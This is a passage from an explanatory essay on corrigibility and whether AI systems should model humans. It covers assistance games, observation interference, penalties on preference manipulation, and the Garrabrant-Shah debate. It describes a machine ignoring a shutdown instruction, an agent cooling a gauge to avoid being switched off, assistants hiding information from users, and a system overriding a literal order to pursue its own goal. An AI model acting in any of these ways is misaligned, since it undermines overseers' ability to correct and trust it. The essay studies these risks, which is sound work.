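If she never makes mistakes, waiting is always at least as good, because her decision gives the machine information about what she wants. If she is wrong 10% of the time, a machine that is more than about 95% sure does better by going ahead without her. Its deference therefore depends on an accurate model of both her wishes and her reliability. In 2018 Ryan Carey described how mistakes in such a model could lead the machine to ignore an instruction to shut down.

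Builders who distrust the model could make the machine wait every time. In the table this rule never loses more than about 0.8 points, and it needs no model of the engineer. But it doesn't help the machine find a polymer she would like, which is the main attraction of an assistance game. A machine that is learning her preferences might notice that she opens a window during moulding and try a recipe with fewer fumes before she complains.

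A machine that shares a person's goals may still limit what she can observe. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied games in which neither the person nor the assistant can see everything. In their definition, an action interferes with her observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given her a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone could reconstruct the second from the first, perhaps by adding random noise, without knowing the true situation. They proved that even an assistant that shares her goals exactly will sometimes interfere, and found three reasons why.

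The assistant may interfere to tell her something. Suppose it knows that one of three sample seals has a hidden crack, and it can communicate only by choosing which data sheets she sees. If she knows that it removes the sheet for any cracked sample, she learns more from the missing sheet than she would have from reading it. Removing a sheet, considered alone, deprives her of information, but the policy as a whole informs her. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, doesn't interfere. This result extends the principle that free information never hurts to two cooperating players.

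But that solution may require her to follow an unnatural convention. If she picks whatever looks best at the time, the assistant may hide facts to find out what she prefers. Suppose one sample is tougher and the other is easier to mould, but the tougher one is so much cheaper that she would choose it whatever her priorities. If the assistant hides the prices, her choice shows whether she cares more about toughness or ease of moulding, and the assistant can use this when it picks a material for 10,000 seals. It wouldn't need to hide anything if she could tell it her priorities.

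The remaining reason is human error. The Boltzmann model, a standard model of imperfect choice, assumes that people choose the better option more reliably when the margin is wider. Suppose one seal is always better than the other, by either 1 point or 9, with equal probability. On a common version of the model, the engineer picks the worse seal 27% of the time when she knows the margin is 1, and almost never when she knows it is 9. If she knows only that the margin averages 5, she picks the worse seal less than 1% of the time. An assistant may therefore hide the exact margin to help her choose well.

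Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though with more uncertainty. A real user would rarely know the policy, so she would see only that the assistant was hiding something, and an assistant that hid things for its own purposes could look the same. This is a version of Garrabrant's worry that overseers may never be able to tell legitimate reasoning about people from manipulation.

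All three calculations require the assistant to predict what a person will infer or choose. A behaviourist genie couldn't plan this sort of interference, because it wouldn't know what she would infer from a missing data sheet. For the same reason, it couldn't work out the clearest way to warn her about the crack.

### Penalties for influencing people

A machine that learns preferences can also change them. Getting the engineer used to fumes might be easier for the genie than designing a polymer without them. In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, studied this problem in recommender systems. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then defined a range of safe changes, such as those that would happen without the system's interference, and optimised the recommender to stay within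 it. In simulations, such recommenders could engage users without manipulating them.

To calculate a penalty of this kind, a system needs knowledge that a behaviourist design excludes. Suppose a reader currently prefers partisan stories 30% of the time, and would prefer them 35% of the time next month if left alone. An inflammatory feed would get 6.1 clicks and raise the figure to 50%, while a moderate feed would get 5 clicks and leave it at 35%. If the system scores each feed by its clicks and subtracts 0.1 for every percentage point above 35%, the inflammatory feed scores 4.6 and the moderate feed scores 5. The system has to predict both the 50% and the 35%, starting from an estimate of what she prefers now. It can't get these figures by counting her clicks, because they depend on which stories she was offered as well as on her preferences. A system that can make these predictions could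 also use them to change her preferences deliberately, and would be rewarded for doing so if the sign of the penalty were reversed.

Builders could use cruder limits that need no such predictions, such as a cap on how many messages the machine sends or a ban on learning from readers' reactions. These would also restrict harmless influence, including good advice. Even with an accurate model, builders would still have to decide which influences to allow. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a machine should aim for when it can change people's preferences, and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or made the machine too cautious.

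Another option is to put the model of people in a separate component. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* recommends this kind of division for long-range effects. One component searches for a solution, and another checks the result against a yes-or-no question, such as whether it would have effects over the following year. The checker can be more capable than the searcher because the machine never uses its answers to shape the solution. Similarly, builders could let a checker predict how a feed would affect readers and keep those predictions from the component that writes the feed.

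Max Harms of MIRI objects that separate components may miss dangers that a single system would detect. He imagines one AI that designs cars and another that checks the designs for long-range effects. Unless the checker has access to the designer's reasoning, both may fail to detect that every car contains an AI that can design more cars.

### Deferring to someone the machine barely models

Builders want a machine to accept correction whether or not it models people. Stopping when told requires little or no understanding of people, since a switch that cuts the power works on any machine that hasn't tampered with it. But a machine that doesn't model minds can still have an incentive to tamper. Suppose the statistics it is allowed to use show that operators press the switch in half of all runs when a gauge reads above 90 degrees, and almost never otherwise. If the machine loses points when it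 stops, it has a reason to cool the gauge, even if it doesn't know that a high reading alarms anyone.

Corrections to a task take more understanding. If the engineer says "softer", she might mean the seal, the edge of the mould, the pressure of the robot's grip or the sound of its alarm. Yudkowsky's exception for some of the programmers' intentions would help here. The machine needs only two bits to record which of the four she meant, and those bits contain nothing about what frightens or flatters her. The exception is harder to limit when the machine has to ask what she meant. To phrase a clear question, it must predict how she will understand the words, and a machine that can do this may also be able to find the wording most likely to get the answer it prefers.

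The explanation of the behaviourism principle in Yudkowsky's 2022 list recommends not modelling other minds at all, but the summary forbids only modelling them "in predictively-accurate detail". Other principles in the list seem to require some understanding of people. Under "Conceptual legibility", the machine should think in concepts that have short descriptions in its operators' language. Under "Operator-looping", people should do vital parts of the thinking themselves whenever they can.

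The same list suggests how a machine might be legible without a detailed model of its operators. It warns against a machine that forms an incomprehensible plan and then searches for words that will make its operators feel they understand it. If the machine reasons in familiar concepts from the start, the operators can inspect its reasoning directly. Its builders would have to supply those concepts or train them in, but the machine wouldn't need to predict what any particular operator would find convincing.

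Harms agrees with the behaviourism entry that a machine shouldn't model hostile aliens in depth, but calls avoiding all models of minds an "extreme overreaction". He doubts that a machine could regularly deal with people without modelling their minds, and notes that even Skinner would probably have said that an animal was "seeking food". He thinks a behaviourist machine probably couldn't be corrigible, because a corrigible machine has to distinguish the people it answers to from everything else in its surroundings, and has to know that "when I say 'shut down' you need to turn off" is not itself an order to shut down.

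That example shows less than Harms suggests. Builders could reserve a shutdown signal that never comes up in conversation, so the machine would have nothing to interpret. His objection is stronger for safeguards that nobody thought of in advance. Yudkowsky ends his list by asking whether a machine could understand corrigibility well enough to imagine what its operators would want and invent the missing principles itself. That would take a deep understanding of people, and he advises against attempting it in a machine built in a hurry. Without that understanding, the builders have to think of every safeguard themselves.

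Potham and Harms propose training a corrigible system whose only goal is to help a designated person, the "principal", understand and correct it. Such a system needs to know a good deal about its principal. They plan to compare several places to keep this knowledge, including the conversation, a written description in the system's instructions, an external database and the network's weights. An auditor could more easily read or delete knowledge kept in the first three than knowledge spread through the weights.

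Some of the examples require less knowledge of the principal than this suggests. In one, the system finds a refrigerator door open. If it closes the door and she wanted the food warm, she can still warm it later, but if it leaves the door open and she had forgotten to close it, nobody can undo the spoilage. So the system closes the door. It could have made this decision almost entirely by reasoning about what is reversible, which a behaviourist genie could do too. But it then tells her what it has done, in case she had an urgent reason for leaving the door open. A genie with no idea of reasons would need a rule to report such actions.

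In another example, she tells the system to throw away all the food in the pantry, but it gives the cans that are still good to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the system has pursued a goal of its own and surprised her, whereas a machine that took the order literally would have passed. Understanding people thus helps a machine obey only if it aims to obey. If training goes slightly wrong, Harms's approach could produce a system with different aims and a detailed knowledge of its principal. Potham and Harms propose experiments to test the approach but report no results.

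### Garrabrant and Shah's disagreement

Garrabrant and Shah reached different conclusions when they discussed human models in 2021, but they agreed that some tasks encourage more modelling of people than others, and that developers should perhaps avoid the tasks closest to manipulation. They also agreed that building a powerful AI for science without human models was unlikely to work.

Garrabrant argued that such a system might be possible, might be enough to "save the world", and might be safer. He thought the combination was still probable enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah said he was more pessimistic about each part, "but not by much". Small differences compound when all three parts have to be true. As a made-up example, if Garrabrant gave each part a 40% chance and Shah gave each 30%, the combined chance would be about 6% for Garrabrant and 3% for Shah. Neither figure would clearly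 settle whether the research was worthwhile. They differed mainly over the alternative. Shah thought that using human models and overseeing them well had a good chance of working, and he preferred a likely plan that could "cut the risk in half". Garrabrant knew of no plan that was likely to work, so he wanted researchers to explore options whose risks they didn't yet understand.

Garrabrant also thought the field was neglecting the option of avoiding human models. To him, most safety plans seemed to resemble either assistance games or Christiano's approach, in which people train an AI by showing it how to break hard questions into easier ones. He suspected that safety researchers had made human models more central to AI, since AI researchers had originally just tried to solve problems. Shah replied that developers would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than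 writing down a reward function, and Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right. Shah agreed that few people worked on avoiding human models, but thought this was because the work would matter only in a narrow set of futures.

The audience asked what a machine limited to science could do for the world. One of Garrabrant's suggestions was to use it to develop brain scanning. People could then run accurate copies of human minds and let those decide what to do next, instead of relying on an AI that imitates human reasoning. He offered this only as a proof of concept. It would put human minds back into the computer, though openly and perhaps with the consent of the people scanned. Someone else pointed out that gaining power through a new technology wouldn't by itself make later AI systems safe.

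Shah and Garrabrant's disagreement about oversight was partly about how a machine learns to reason. Garrabrant hoped that builders could speed up the search for good methods by specifying some of what they know about good decisions. Shah accepted that this could help, but he expected human examples to supply far more. He wouldn't put resources into avoiding human models, though he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

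### AlphaFold and human text

Shah's example of science without human models is the 2020 version of AlphaFold, which DeepMind trained on known protein structures from a public archive and on the sequences of related proteins. It learned nothing from human writing. The archive slightly reflects human interests, because laboratories study some proteins more than others for medical reasons, but not in a way that could teach anyone how to persuade a biologist. But people decided that protein structures were worth predicting and spent decades collecting the examples. AlphaFold answers one kind of question and can't choose the next one, so it is closer to a narrow AI than to a genie.

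In games with simple rules, a machine can learn a great deal without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by studying human games of Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and in 2017 DeepMind reported that it had won 100 games to 0 against the version that defeated Lee Sedol. Go suits this kind of learning because a program can simulate the game perfectly and tell who has won. Garrabrant hoped that builders could turn some scientific problems, such as designing a quantum computer, into mathematical questions with the same advantages, but he said this would be very hard.

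More recent systems cover other subjects. Evo 2, which a team led by the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from trillions of letters of DNA instead of human text. Its training data include human genomes, which contain a lot of information about people's bodies but very little about how they would judge a report. DeepMind trained the language model in AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, on about 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems.

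The systems with the widest abilities in mathematics learned much more from human writing. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which it described in full in 2025, is rewarded by a program that checks formal proofs, so nobody's opinion of a proof affects the score. But it started from a network trained on code and mathematical text, and it practised on millions of problems that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical writing. In July 2025, a language model from OpenAI and another from Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs in ordinary language. The strongest general systems for mathematics and science in 2026 are also language models.

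This record supports Shah's expectation that general reasoning would come from people. It supports Garrabrant's hope only for particular subjects. It doesn't show that general reasoning requires human text, since that text is plentiful and easy to get, and developers have had little reason to try without it.

Another experiment is relevant to Garrabrant's worry that machines trained only on results would reason in alien ways. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained mainly by rewarding correct answers, with no human examples of reasoning at that stage. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its written reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then added readable examples to the training of its main model, R1. Even R1-Zero had started from a network trained on human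 text, so it could have learned about people before the reward training began.
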